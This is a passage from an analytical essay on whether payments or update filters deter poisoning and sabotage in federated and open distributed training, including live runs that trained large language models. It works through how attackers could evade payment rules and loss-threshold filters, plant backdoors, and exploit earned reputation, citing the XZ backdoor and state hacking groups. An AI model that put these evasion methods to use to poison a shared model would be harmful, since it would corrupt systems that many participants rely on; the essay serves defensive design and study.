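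An attacker who needs only one round to plant a backdoor, as in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, can lose the deposit once and still have the backdoor in the model. The deposit then acts as the price of an attack, much as the parents at the nursery treated the fine for lateness as the price of extra childcare.

Without a server, it is also less clear who would collect the money. Dorner and colleagues note that clients could run the payment rule among themselves if they can credibly commit to the payments. In Chen and Wang's network, two neighbours can each check what one owes the other, but this check does not force the debtor to pay.

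### Distortions that add up

The guarantee would still depend on firms' motives even if the proofs covered every possible update. The proofs for the game of estimating an average nearly do, since a firm may combine noise of any size with almost any shift. The proofs for many rounds of training cover a much narrower range of updates.

The theorem of Dorner and colleagues does not cover shifts in a constant direction, which can do more damage than random noise for the same fine. Suppose a client distorts its update by a length of 1 in each of 100 rounds, and ignore the fact that training tends to correct earlier errors. Random distortions partly cancel, so their sum typically has a length of about 10, while distortions in the same direction add up to 100. The fine depends on the squared distance in each round, so on average it is the same for both. A value of C that makes noise unprofitable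 may therefore be too low to deter a steady shift, even if the client has a money weight of 1.

The researchers argue that the server could neutralise such shifts. If it can adjust its own model at every step, then in any equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best response to the other's, it would subtract any shift that didn't happen to improve the model. This is correct for equilibrium, but a real server would have to work out the direction of the attack from updates that also differ for innocent reasons, and an attacker has every reason to keep that direction secret.

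### Reversed and missing updates

The rule that Chakarov and colleagues propose for clients who exaggerate charges only for the length of an update, so a client pays the same for reversing its update as for sending it honestly.

The paper's description of the game allows a client to multiply its gradient by any factor a with |a| ≥ 1, including −1, which reverses the gradient, but the proof assumes that a ≥ 1. The result for more general manipulations has a condition on direction that also excludes reversal. The guarantee therefore applies only to positive factors.

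This restriction is necessary because the theorem places few conditions on what clients want. A client's reward may even increase when others do badly. If reversal were allowed, such a client could do harm without paying more than an honest one, whatever the value of C.

The earlier example with four clients, in which honest training settles at x = 1.25, shows how serious this can be. Suppose client 3 reverses its gradient. The four reports then add up to

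$$2x + 2(x-1) - 6(x-2) + 2(x-0.5) = 9 .$$

The sum is 9 at every value of x, so each round pushes x further down and training never converges. In a round at x = 1.25, client 3 pays 17.33Cₜ. Its payments grow as x falls, because its gradient becomes longer, but at every value of x it pays exactly what an honest client with the same data would pay.

Client 3 could also send nothing. At x = 1.25, it would then receive 2.92Cₜ instead of paying 17.33Cₜ. A self-interested client's main reason not to do this is that it would lose its influence over the model, but that loss would not deter a client that wants the project to fail for lack of useful data.

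### Holding a model still

The same issue arises in Chen and Wang's network, which has no server. They believe that amplifying gradients and adding noise cover every profitable manipulation studied in earlier work on distributed learning. They also prove that sending neighbours a false model is equivalent to altering one's gradient in some way. But the altered gradient need not be an amplified honest gradient plus noise, so the proof does not extend the guarantee to all false models.

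A participant's payment depends on the difference between successive changes in its parameters, so a participant that changes its model by the same amount each round scores zero. One that never changes its model also scores zero, except in the first round, when the rule treats the previous model as zero.

In a network of two participants, each is meant to give equal weight to its own model and the other's. The honest one has the loss x², which is lowest at x = 0. The other keeps its model fixed at 5. In each round, the honest participant moves halfway to 5 and then takes a step back towards 0. The step back shrinks as the learning rate falls, but the participant still moves halfway to 5 every round. With a learning rate of 0.4/(t + 1)^0.55, its model is at about 4.83 after 1,000 rounds and 4.95 after 10,000.

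After the first round, the participant that stays at 5 never pays. Its honest neighbour pays it a small amount whenever the neighbour's own changes are uneven, and raising C in those later rounds would only increase these payments. This does not contradict Chen and Wang's theorem, which does not cover keeping a model fixed, but it shows that the rule can reward a participant for taking control of the result.

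Chen and Wang discuss free-riding, in which a participant contributes no gradient of its own. They point out that a zero gradient does not guarantee a low score, because the score also depends on how much neighbouring models disagree. They add that a free-rider ends up with a worse model for itself. The first argument does not apply to a participant that ignores its neighbours' models, and the second applies only to one that wants a model suited to its own data. Chen and Wang leave attacks meant to disrupt the system to future work.

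### Charging for reversal

Designers can close some of these gaps by changing what they pay for. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* begins with an older rule, Correlated Agreement, which pays two clients when their reports match more often than chance would predict. The rule does not check whether the reports mean the same thing, so the pattern is just as strong if clients swap every 0 and 1. The paper calculates that, with two labels, honest reports and coordinated swapping both have an expected score of 0.5. In its experiment, one client that reversed the signs of its updates made the shared model worse and still received full pay.

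The newer rule pays only when two reports are identical, and it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If both labels are equally common and clients make no errors, a client paired with an honest one scores 0.5 for reporting honestly and −0.5 for reversing every report. In tests on fine-tuning language models in four subject areas, clients that reversed their signs received strongly negative rewards.

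The older rule paid the attacker in full, so it failed regardless of the attacker's motive. The newer rule charges the attacker, but that gives a client a reason to stop only if it cares about the charge. The proof shows that honesty earns the most money, but it defines utility as expected payment minus the cost of effort, with no term for what happens to the model. Whether honesty is also best for a client that gains from a damaged model depends on the size of that gain and on w.

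The charge may also be out of proportion to the harm. Under the same simple assumptions, a client that reverses a random 1% of its signs scores 0.49 instead of 0.5 and loses only 2% of its reward. An attack that needs few changes would therefore cost even a client with w = 1 very little.

The guarantees of Chakarov and colleagues and of Chen and Wang also assume that all the other clients are honest. Dorner's bound on noise holds whatever the other clients do, and the newer agreement rule needs only an honest majority.

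### Why researchers accept these limits

Dorner and colleagues had a good reason to choose a narrow model of dishonesty. Research on Byzantine clients usually assumes that some fraction of participants collude and send the worst possible updates. Under that assumption, even the best method leaves an error that depends on the hostile fraction and does not shrink as more clients join. If a tenth of clients are hostile, growing from 100 clients to 10,000 reduces the ordinary sampling variance a hundredfold but does not remove this error. A firm with plenty of its own data may therefore gain little by sharing.

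Clients that instead respond to payments have a reason not to send the worst possible updates. In the game of estimating an average, each firm's error at the honest equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would if everyone were honest by nature. Competing firms with accountants and shareholders may well be more likely to respond to payments than to conspire to send the worst possible updates.

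The researchers describe payments as a complement to robust methods rather than a replacement. Robust methods can reduce the effect of manipulated updates but not eliminate it, while payments are meant to stop clients from sending such updates.

The better learning rate depends on every client having enough reason to avoid the fine. The theorem for estimating an average uses plain averaging, which lets one client move the result by any amount. A single client that ignores the fine (w = 0) can therefore make the error arbitrarily large, however many honest clients take part.

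## Which attackers do not respond to payments

A deposit of D deters a client only if wD is at least G, the client's gain from sabotage. This condition can fail for different reasons, and the reason affects what else might stop the attacker.

| Attacker | Does it value money? | Why a fine fails |
|---|---|---|
| State agency seeking sabotage or influence | Hardly, for this purpose | The sum is trivial next to the goal |
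| Group committed to a cause | Hardly | Members accept the loss |
| Rival with a large outside gain | Yes | The gain exceeds anything the server can collect |
| Intruder on an honest client's computer | Perhaps | The owner pays |
| Patient attacker | Perhaps | Past earnings can cover the fine, which may come after the damage |

These types overlap. A state agency could take over a bank's computer, for example, and then wait for years before using it.

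### States that prepare for sabotage

In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners issued *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The advisory describes long intrusions with no financial purpose by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations.

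The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt the equipment that runs physical services. They inferred this because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage and it mostly stayed quiet after stealing passwords. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

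An organisation that spends years on access it may never use is unlikely to change its plans because of a fine. This can be true even if its money weight is above zero. If an agency values the failure of a shared fraud detector at €50 million, losing a €500,000 deposit costs it 1% of that, even if it counts the whole loss. The same applies to an agency that wants to influence a model's output instead of disabling it.

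However, the advisory concerns ordinary computer networks, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of a state poisoning a federated model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

### State hackers who steal for money

State backing alone does not make an attacker indifferent to payments. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for stealing more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The group's earlier thefts include $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit.

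The group also seems to weigh financial risks. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes the money. This risk is considerable, since security experts estimated that about $3 billion of the Binance funds had already been frozen. Giving up part of the proceeds to avoid such losses makes sense only if the group values money.

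Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US authorities have linked TraderTraitor to earlier thefts meant to raise revenue for the North Korean regime, and that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funding for the regime's weapons. The money serves political ends, but a government that needs it for weapons has more reason to care about a fine. If a group like this joined a federated learning scheme, it might well care more about collecting the payments than about damaging the model.

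A single government can have several aims at once. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to break into American networks for intelligence gathering, future disruption and financial gain (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Gabbard did not assign each purpose to a particular country. A designer who knows which state is behind a client therefore still does not know how much the client values money.

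### Indifferent attackers with small budgets

Groups committed to a cause are harder to document. Gabbard warned that "financially or ideologically motivated" groups outside governments were becoming bolder, but her cybercrime examples were ransomware and data extortion, which are usually done for money. Game theorists have described such attackers. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) points to a small body of work on players who benefit when a system performs poorly or when other players suffer. One measure from this work, the "price of malice", is how much worse a system of self-interested players does once malicious players join.

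A group of activists could be willing to sacrifice any amount of money and still be limited by a small budget. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of attacks on federated learning, puts the price of a physical device at about $25. An attacker who bought devices would then have to modify each one to send false updates.

The largest system in that evaluation has 34,000 clients. Controlling 1% of them would take 340 devices, or $8,500. Controlling 25%, a share that some earlier attacks assumed, would take 8,500 devices, or $212,500. In a system with ten million phones, even 1% would cost $2.5 million, excluding labour. An attacker could instead pay for access to a network of hacked devices or compromise a popular app, but both require money or skill.

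A fine does not deter a group that is indifferent to money, but it can use up the group's funds. If each attempt costs €500 and the group has €10,000, it can make at most 20 attempts. A large bank could afford thousands, but if it values money fully, it has no reason to make any attempt that costs more than it would gain. Deposits can therefore limit attackers they do not deter, provided the attackers pay with their own money.

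### Rivals, and the fear of detection

A company motivated by profit may still sabotage a shared model if it gains more elsewhere than the server can take from it. Suppose a bank has deposited €500,000 and would win €2 million of business if its competitors' joint fraud detector failed. After losing the deposit, it would still be €1.5 million ahead. The argument for this type of attacker rests on models of competing firms, such as the one by Dorner and colleagues, rather than on recorded incidents.

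This calculation assumes that the bank is certain to lose its deposit. An attacker that might escape detection has to consider the chance of being caught. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (Del Pozzo, Bonomi and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a storage system where several servers keep copies of the same value. A compromised server gains G if it prevents a user from reading the correct value. If the user detects the false answer, the system excludes the server, and the server loses D.

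The researchers call such a server "rational malicious". The self-interested participants described by Aiyer and colleagues break the rules to save costs, but this server benefits directly when the system fails. It also wants to keep its access to the stored data, so it has something to lose. If q is the probability that the user can detect a false answer, attacking has an expected value of

$$(1-q)\,G - q\,D .$$

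Honest behaviour has a value of zero, so the server does better to behave when

$$q > \frac{G}{G+D} .$$

The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its own payoffs imply this direction.

For the bank with G = €2 million and D = €500,000, the chance of detection must exceed 80%. Raising the deposit to €2 million would lower the threshold to 50%. These figures apply only if detection cancels the gain, as it does in the storage model. In federated learning, the server must catch the bad update before adding it to the model. If it discovers the attack afterwards, the bank keeps its €2 million and loses only the deposit, so with a €500,000 deposit the attack is profitable even when detection is certain.

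Del Pozzo and colleagues could not change what attackers gain or lose, so they designed a system that makes detection more likely. The user who last stored a value can recognise a false answer, but other users usually cannot. All users are anonymous, so a server cannot tell who sent a request. The user who stores a value also sends extra read requests, so that the timing of messages does not reveal the sender.

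If one of 50 users can detect the lie, q is about 1/50, so the loss from exclusion must be roughly 50 times the gain from one successful attack. If it is, the system works even when all servers but one are malicious, as long as they do not collude.

In this model, D can be something other than money, so an attacker with w = 0 may ignore fines but still fear exclusion. Volt Typhoon worked hard to stay hidden. According to CISA, it deleted selected log entries and used tools already on the networks instead of malware. It may also have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours.

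Such an attacker falls between the self-interested client and one that nothing can deter. It might behave honestly for as long as it needs access. The risk of losing that access could discourage small, repeated attacks, but it does little to deter a saboteur who can do all the intended damage in a single round.

### When the owner pays

An intruder can also attack through a client that belongs to someone else. The server then fines the owner, who did nothing wrong. The intruder's own payment is zero, so neither a larger fine nor a larger w deters them. By contrast, an attacker who buys a phone instead of hijacking one stands to lose any deposit they post.

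Attackers already hijack other people's equipment. CISA reports that Volt Typhoon infected outdated Cisco and NETGEAR routers in homes and small offices to support its operations. Inside its victims' networks, it relied mainly on real accounts with stolen passwords. Thieves use similar methods. Binance first blamed its loss on an engineer's compromised laptop, Greig writes, before investigators found additional points of breach. Neither case involved a federated learning client, but a client is also a computer that an intruder can take over.

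Controlling many clients is a greater obstacle for attackers. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of clients, as some earlier research does, because breaking into so many devices is expensive. A small share is more plausible, but in a consortium of five hospitals, an attacker who compromises one computer already controls 20% of the clients.

Fines could help expose intruders, because a hospital that receives an unexplained charge has a reason to check its computers. But a phone owner may leave the scheme instead, and a hospital that cannot find the cause might do the same. The fine would then remove an honest participant, while the attacker moved on to another participant's device.

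### Years of useful work before an attack

An attacker can also behave well until it is ready to attack. The best-documented example involves XZ Utils, an open-source set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it alone for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows an account called Jia Tan, whose first contribution, in October 2021, was harmless. In the spring of 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

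In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it let the attacker run any command on a server through the remote login program. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins were using an unusual amount of processing power and traced the cause about a month after the release. By then, the malicious versions had reached only test editions of the major Linux systems.

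In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the attack from the project's records. They found that Jia Tan made only eight malicious changes to the code in almost two and a half years, all of them in 2024. Jia Tan's other work included competent code reviews, but most of it was documentation and translation, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny. The researchers consider such behaviour hard to distinguish from a keen, honest contributor's, even in hindsight.

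The motive remains unknown. The Intercept (2024) described a "sophisticated, meticulous operation" without identifying who led it, and no government appears to have publicly attributed it since. Whoever was responsible might have wanted to spy, cause disruption or sell access. The case is good evidence that patient attackers exist, but not that they are indifferent to money.

A patient client in federated learning could collect payments while it behaves honestly and attack later. How much it saves depends on the payment rule. Under the fines for rival firms, an honest client's payments average zero, so it accumulates little. The newer agreement rule gives an expected score of 0.5 for an honest report and −0.5 for a reversed one. With one comparison per round, 100 honest rounds earn an expected 50, and a reversed report in the next round reduces that total by 1%, to 49.5.

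Timing may be harder to control in federated learning. The XZ backdoor appeared shortly before planned releases of two major Linux systems, when the project was especially busy. A phone must wait for the server to select it. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks 10% of clients at random each round, an attacker who needs the same client in five consecutive rounds has a one in 100,000 chance of getting them. An attacker who needs only one round waits ten rounds on average, and a bank that takes part in every round does not have to wait.

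### Is most misconduct self-interested?

Supporters of payment rules could reply that these attackers are rare. Most cheating clients may want a model that suits them better or an advantage over a competitor, and payments can change their behaviour.

Some evidence supports this view. North Korea accounts for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis cited by Greig, so even state hackers often work for money. Most industrial platforms for federated learning still use plain averaging, yet there appears to be no public record of a state exploiting this.

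But statistics on stolen cryptocurrency cover theft, so they cannot show how often other systems are sabotaged. Neither Greig nor Gabbard estimates what share of misconduct is self-interested, in federated learning or elsewhere. At least one capable group, Volt Typhoon, has spent years preparing for disruption.

Even if the reply is correct, a large system may contain such an attacker. Suppose one client in a thousand is payment-indifferent and these clients are spread at random. The chance that a group includes at least one is 0.5% for five clients, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. With plain averaging, one such client can be enough to ruin the model. Small groups are not necessarily safer, because attackers choose their targets. A fraud detector shared by five banks may attract more attackers than a keyboard model trained on millions of phones.

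A designer who cannot learn each client's motive can instead plan for a maximum number of hostile clients. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer illustrate this with four boxes labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4. Each box contains the amount of money on its label, except for one that is empty. A player who always opens the box labelled 8 may get nothing. Choosing at random among the first three, with probabilities of about 27%, 31% and 43%, guarantees an average of at least 4.27, whichever box is empty. The player needs to know that only one box is empty, but not why someone emptied it.

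## What tests and live training runs show: payment or filter?

A designer who cannot tell which clients are indifferent to money can still test the updates they send. A filter keeps updates that fail a test out of the aggregation, whatever the client's motive. Several systems combine a filter with payments, and often the same test decides whether a client is paid and whether its update enters the model. If such a system withstands an attack, readers can easily credit the payments with what the filter did. One way to separate the two effects is to ask what would have happened if the server had paid nothing, or if it had paid as planned but accepted every update.

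### A reward and a filter in one test

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) presents its design as an economic defence that makes attacks irrational. The server keeps 200 correctly labelled examples that the clients never see. Each client sends its whole trained model, and the server measures that model's loss on the 200 examples. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes its model in a plain average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Taking part costs each client 2 per round, so a client gains 8 if the server accepts its model and loses 2 if not.

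The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. Both have ten classes. They divided the data unevenly among 100 clients and trained for 40 rounds. Between 30% and 50% of the clients were hostile and shifted every label by one, so that their models learned to call a 3 a 4 and a 4 a 5. For comparison, the researchers ran plain averaging and Krum, a form of robust aggregation that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The final accuracies were:

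| Data | Hostile clients | Plain averaging | Krum | Reward and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 50% | 35.4% | 0.33% | 80.7% |

The new design beat plain averaging by less than two percentage points when 30% of clients were hostile, and by a large margin only when half were.

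Krum's 0.33% accuracy looks implausible. Commey and colleagues call it near random, but random guessing among ten equally common classes would score about 10%. Krum may have picked a hostile client's model in the last round, since a model that has learned to shift every label is wrong almost every time. But Krum scored 82% on MNIST against the same attack, and Commey and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison also puts Krum at a disadvantage, because it relies on an honest majority and there isn't one when 50% of clients are hostile. The new design can still use its 200 clean examples.

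### The same accuracy without the pay

The hostile clients in these experiments are scripted to shift their labels in every round regardless of what they earn, so the payments cannot affect what they send. The filter therefore accounts for the entire difference in accuracy between this method and plain averaging. On MNIST with half the clients hostile, accuracy would still have been 96.7% if the server had kept the filter and paid nothing, but 43.5%, as with plain averaging, if it had paid as planned and averaged every model.

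The case for the payments therefore rests on the paper's proof, which defines a client's utility as its payment minus its cost. A poisoned model almost never passes the test, so a client that sends one can expect to lose 2 and would do better not taking part. But this utility leaves out what the client gains from a damaged model, even for clients the paper calls malicious, so the proof shows only that a client with nothing to gain from an attack will not spend money on one.

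The missing term is easy to add. Let B be the value to the client of getting one poisoned model into the average, q the chance that this model passes the filter and w the client's money weight. If honest models always pass, honesty is worth 10w − 2w, and an attack is worth q(B + 10w) − 2w. The attack is the better choice when

$$B > 10\,w\,\frac{1-q}{q} .$$

For a client that values money fully (w = 1), an attack with a 1% chance of passing is worthwhile only if B exceeds 990. B must exceed 90 at a 10% chance and 10 at a 50% chance. If w is 0.01, these thresholds are a hundred times lower, and if w is zero, any gain makes the attack worthwhile.

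The formula also shows how much the payment depends on the filter. When q reaches 100%, the server pays as much for a poisoned model as for an honest one, so the threshold is zero for every client. The same test decides both filtering and payment, so an attacker who gets past the filter also earns the full reward.

Payments could still add hostile clients' data to the model by persuading them to act honestly, whereas a filter discards whatever they send. The experiments suggest that the gain might be small, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.2 on FashionMNIST when the number of honest clients fell from 70 to 50. The gain might be much larger for hospitals, since each may have patients with rare conditions. Payments might also persuade honest clients to join, but an experiment with a fixed set of 100 clients cannot test this.

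The reported payment totals do not add up, so they cannot be used to work out how many poisoned models got through. With half of the 100 clients honest, paying each of them 10 per round for 40 rounds would cost 20,000, but the total given for MNIST is 31,200. This matches an honest client's average gain of 7.79 multiplied by 40 rounds and all 100 clients, so the calculation may have treated hostile clients as honest.

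The average gain is a better measure of the filter's mistakes. An honest client that always passed would gain 8 per round. The average gains of 7.79 on MNIST and 7.56 on FashionMNIST imply that the filter rejected about 2% of honest models on MNIST and 4% on FashionMNIST. Most of these rejections probably came early, since the researchers report that the average gain soon approached 8.

### What the filter would let through

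A threshold of 2.5 is easy to meet if the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for this kind of task. For each example, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A model that has learned nothing and gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so it would pass and earn the full reward.

A client could also return the model it received without training it. Once the shared model is reasonably good, this copy would pass too. If training accounts for most of the cost of 2, a client that skips it would gain nearly 10, compared with 8 for honest work. The proof doesn't cover this case because it allows only two actions, sending an honest update or a poisoned one. Honesty may therefore not be the best option even for a client that cares only about money.

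The filter worked against the scripted attack because those clients' models were confidently wrong. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, well above the threshold of 2.5. A more careful attacker could pass easily by limiting the errors to one class, for example with a model that misreads nearly every 7 as a 1. If all ten digits are equally common and the model has a loss of 0.1 on nine of them, its average loss stays below 2.5 as long as its loss on the remaining digit is below 24.1.

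A lower threshold would catch this attack, but it would also reject more honest clients with unusual data. Early in training, when every model is poor, it might reject everyone. Commey and colleagues suggest that future work try a threshold that adapts over time.

They also leave backdoors to future work. A backdoor would hardly change the loss on the server's 200 ordinary examples, so a check based on that loss could miss it. The same problem affects any filter that judges updates by their performance on ordinary data.

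### Measuring a client without stopping it

The experiments on payment rules have the opposite weakness. In the tests by Dorner and colleagues, the fines had no effect on training, so a noisy client damaged the model just as much under the highest fine as under none. The tests show that cheating would be unprofitable, which is what the theory addresses, but a client could still cheat at a loss. Chen and Wang found less damage under their rule, but only when the manipulators chose the most profitable strategy.

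Before a server can reward good work, it needs a score for each client's contribution. In *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020), working in Delft and Lyon, tested whether three common scores distinguish honest clients from hostile ones.

- **Influence** is the shared model's accuracy with the client minus its accuracy without the client.
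- **Reputation** asks only whether the client improved accuracy, yes or no, and averages the answers over five periods.
- **The Shapley value**, an idea from game theory, averages the accuracy a client adds over every order in which the clients could have joined.

Influence and the Shapley value can differ a lot when clients have similar data. Suppose a model scores 10% with no clients, 60% with client A alone, 50% with client B alone and 70% with both. Influence gives A 20 points and B 10, which leaves half of the 60-point improvement unassigned. The Shapley value averages the 50 points A adds if it joins first and the 20 it adds if it joins second, which gives A 35. B gets 25 by the same method, so the two shares add up to the full 60.

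The experiment used four clients with 6,000 photographs each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. Up to three clients were hostile and gave a random wrong label to 10%, 30%, 50% or all of their images. On average, all three methods scored honest clients higher than hostile ones. The Shapley value separated them best, and Influence separated them less clearly. With three hostile clients, Influence scores were almost the same whether those clients mislabelled 10% or half of their images.

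The exact Shapley value is the best score, but it also takes the most computation because it requires the accuracy of every possible group of clients. There are 16 groups for four clients and more than a million for 20.

Huang and colleagues scored clients' contributions but excluded no one, so even perfect scores would not have reduced the damage to the model. They suggest removing low-scoring clients as a possible next step, which would turn the score into a filter. If a server used the score only to reduce payments, it would protect the model only if the hostile clients wanted money.

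### Paying strangers to train a language model

Tests with scripted clients are a poor guide to how strangers behave when real money is at stake. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe a live test of a system called Gauntlet. Anyone with an internet connection could register on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for work on AI, and help train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Participants needed no approval, did not have to identify themselves, and received cryptocurrency according to the value of their updates.

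The participants trained on a public collection of web text instead of private data, so this is not federated learning in the strict sense. It also makes filtering easier, because participants who draw their text at random from the same collection should send fairly similar updates, whereas updates from honest hospitals may differ a great deal.

Validators, who must deposit a stake, score the updates of five randomly chosen participants in each round. A validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of the participant's update and measures the loss again. The score is the drop in loss, so a fall from 3.00 to 2.98 scores 0.02. A harmful update usually raises the loss and receives a negative score.

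These scores vary widely from round to round, even for a participant that never changes its method. Gauntlet therefore ranks the five participants and uses the ranking to adjust each one's long-term rating, much as online games rate their players.

Another check discourages copying, since participants can see each other's updates and could resubmit someone else's good work. In every round, the system assigns each participant its own portion of text. An update trained on that portion should reduce the loss there more than on other text. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if the update works better on the other text, and keeps a running average. The average is positive for a participant that does its assigned work and close to zero for one that does not.

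Quicker checks cover more participants. They test whether an update arrives on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model is within about three training steps of the validator's. Each failed check cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row would reduce it to 24% of its original value.

A participant's final score is its rating multiplied by its running average. The system uses this number both to set rewards and to choose updates:

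- A participant's reward depends on the square of the amount by which its score exceeds the lowest one. One account that is 2 points above the minimum therefore earns twice as much as two accounts that are each 1 point above it. This encourages people to put all their computing power behind one account.
- The 15 participants with the highest scores each get an equal share in the next update to the model. Everyone else's updates have no effect.

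Without rewards, selecting the top 15 would still protect the model, though far fewer people might take part. The best evidence that the rewards mattered is that, during the first half of the 20,000 rounds, the model improved faster than a comparison model trained centrally with 15 workers and a standard amount of text. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants processed extra text or improved their settings to earn more. They could not measure how much text each participant used, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

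Rewards may also help the filter indirectly, because they attract competitors whom a saboteur must outscore to reach the top 15. But the saboteur collects the same rewards along the way, and these help pay for the attack.

### The risks that Gauntlet leaves open

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive system may still fail to detect a malicious participant. They also acknowledge that a participant may send a single destructive update before its score falls, such as an enormous one that disrupts the model even if the system includes it only once.

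The second danger is that someone could build up a good record and then use it once to submit a harmful update, much as the XZ attacker exploited earned trust. Fifteen updates enter the model in each round, but the validators test only five participants, so most updates get in because of the participant's past record. The quick checks cover all of the top 15 in every round, but an update can arrive on time and in the right format and still be harmful.

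To limit the damage, the system scales every update to the same length before combining them. It then keeps only the sign of each number in the result, so every parameter moves up or down by the same small amount. Without scaling, keeping only the sign would offer little protection. If 14 participants sent +1 for some parameter and one sent −100, the total would be −86 and the parameter would move the wrong way. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the impact of faulty and malicious participants, but they give no figures.

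Their controlled simulations compared an ordinary participant with one that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings quickly separated the three, which shows that they can detect extra effort and technical trouble, as a reward system most needs to do. The simulations did not include an attacker, and a saboteur who is trying to look like a good participant is much harder to detect.

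### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open run in which the same system trained a far larger language model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The safeguards were largely the same, except that the system now scaled each update relative to the median length.

At least 70 accounts contributed. The researchers consider this a minimum because accounts can change hands, although one owner may also run several. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, powerful data-centre chips. This requirement may have deterred casual attackers more than any fine could, but it would hardly deter a state agency.

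On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates. It left out the other 7.5, or 31%. Some failed the checks or were of low quality, and some may have been left out because the system accepted at most 20 per round. Lidin and colleagues do not say how many of the rejected updates were honest failures, attempts to collect rewards without working, or deliberate sabotage.

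The same averages suggest that competition did little to keep saboteurs out. On average, updates filled 16.9 of the 20 places, so some places were often free. In those rounds, a saboteur could get in by passing the checks, without outscoring anyone.

The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 84.3%. These results rule out an attack that ruined the model's general abilities, but they don't rule out backdoors.

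### An open run without payments

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training run that relied on control instead of rewards. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, to train a language model called Pluralis-8B. The paper describes no payments to contributors, although they could see their score and rank on a public dashboard.

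Agora, the software behind the run, divides the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine holds only one. Contributors could work only on the five middle stages. Pluralis Research, the company that organised the run, operated the first and last stages itself and kept four of its own machines in each of the middle five.

A central service called the Authorizer controlled who could join. It could check that a machine had enough memory, had a fast enough connection, was reachable by other machines and ran an unmodified copy of the software. Each operator also had to log in, so that the company could ban anyone who misbehaved. Successful applicants received a short-lived, signed digital credential. Other machines refused connections from anyone without one, and the company could remove a participant by not renewing theirs.

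Machines working on the same stage trained separately and regularly averaged part of their parameters. Only the company's machines calculated these averages. Contributors sent in their parameters and received the result, so they could not disrupt a round by disconnecting halfway through the calculation.

They could still send false numbers if they got around the software check, and a machine's owner has many ways to interfere with what it reports. The averages were weighted by the number of examples each machine had processed, and each machine kept its own count. The safeguards that Avraham and colleagues describe for the averaging step deal with late or missing data. The run seems to have relied mainly on the admission checks and on alerts about unusual training behaviour to protect against false data.

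The tests also focused on machines that fail. The researchers made machines hang or quit at different points during averaging and found that training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed a round, then recovered once the faulty ones were removed. In the live run, many contributors left at once around step 40,000, and the model recovered within a few thousand steps. A saboteur's machine poses a different problem, because it would send the wrong numbers on time.

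The admission records also don't show how many people tried to attack. The Authorizer received 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses and rejected 99.98% of the requests, nearly always because the run was full or the request was malformed. Less than 0.5% of the rejections were for other reasons, which included modified software but also outdated software, invalid access tokens and machines that others could not reach.

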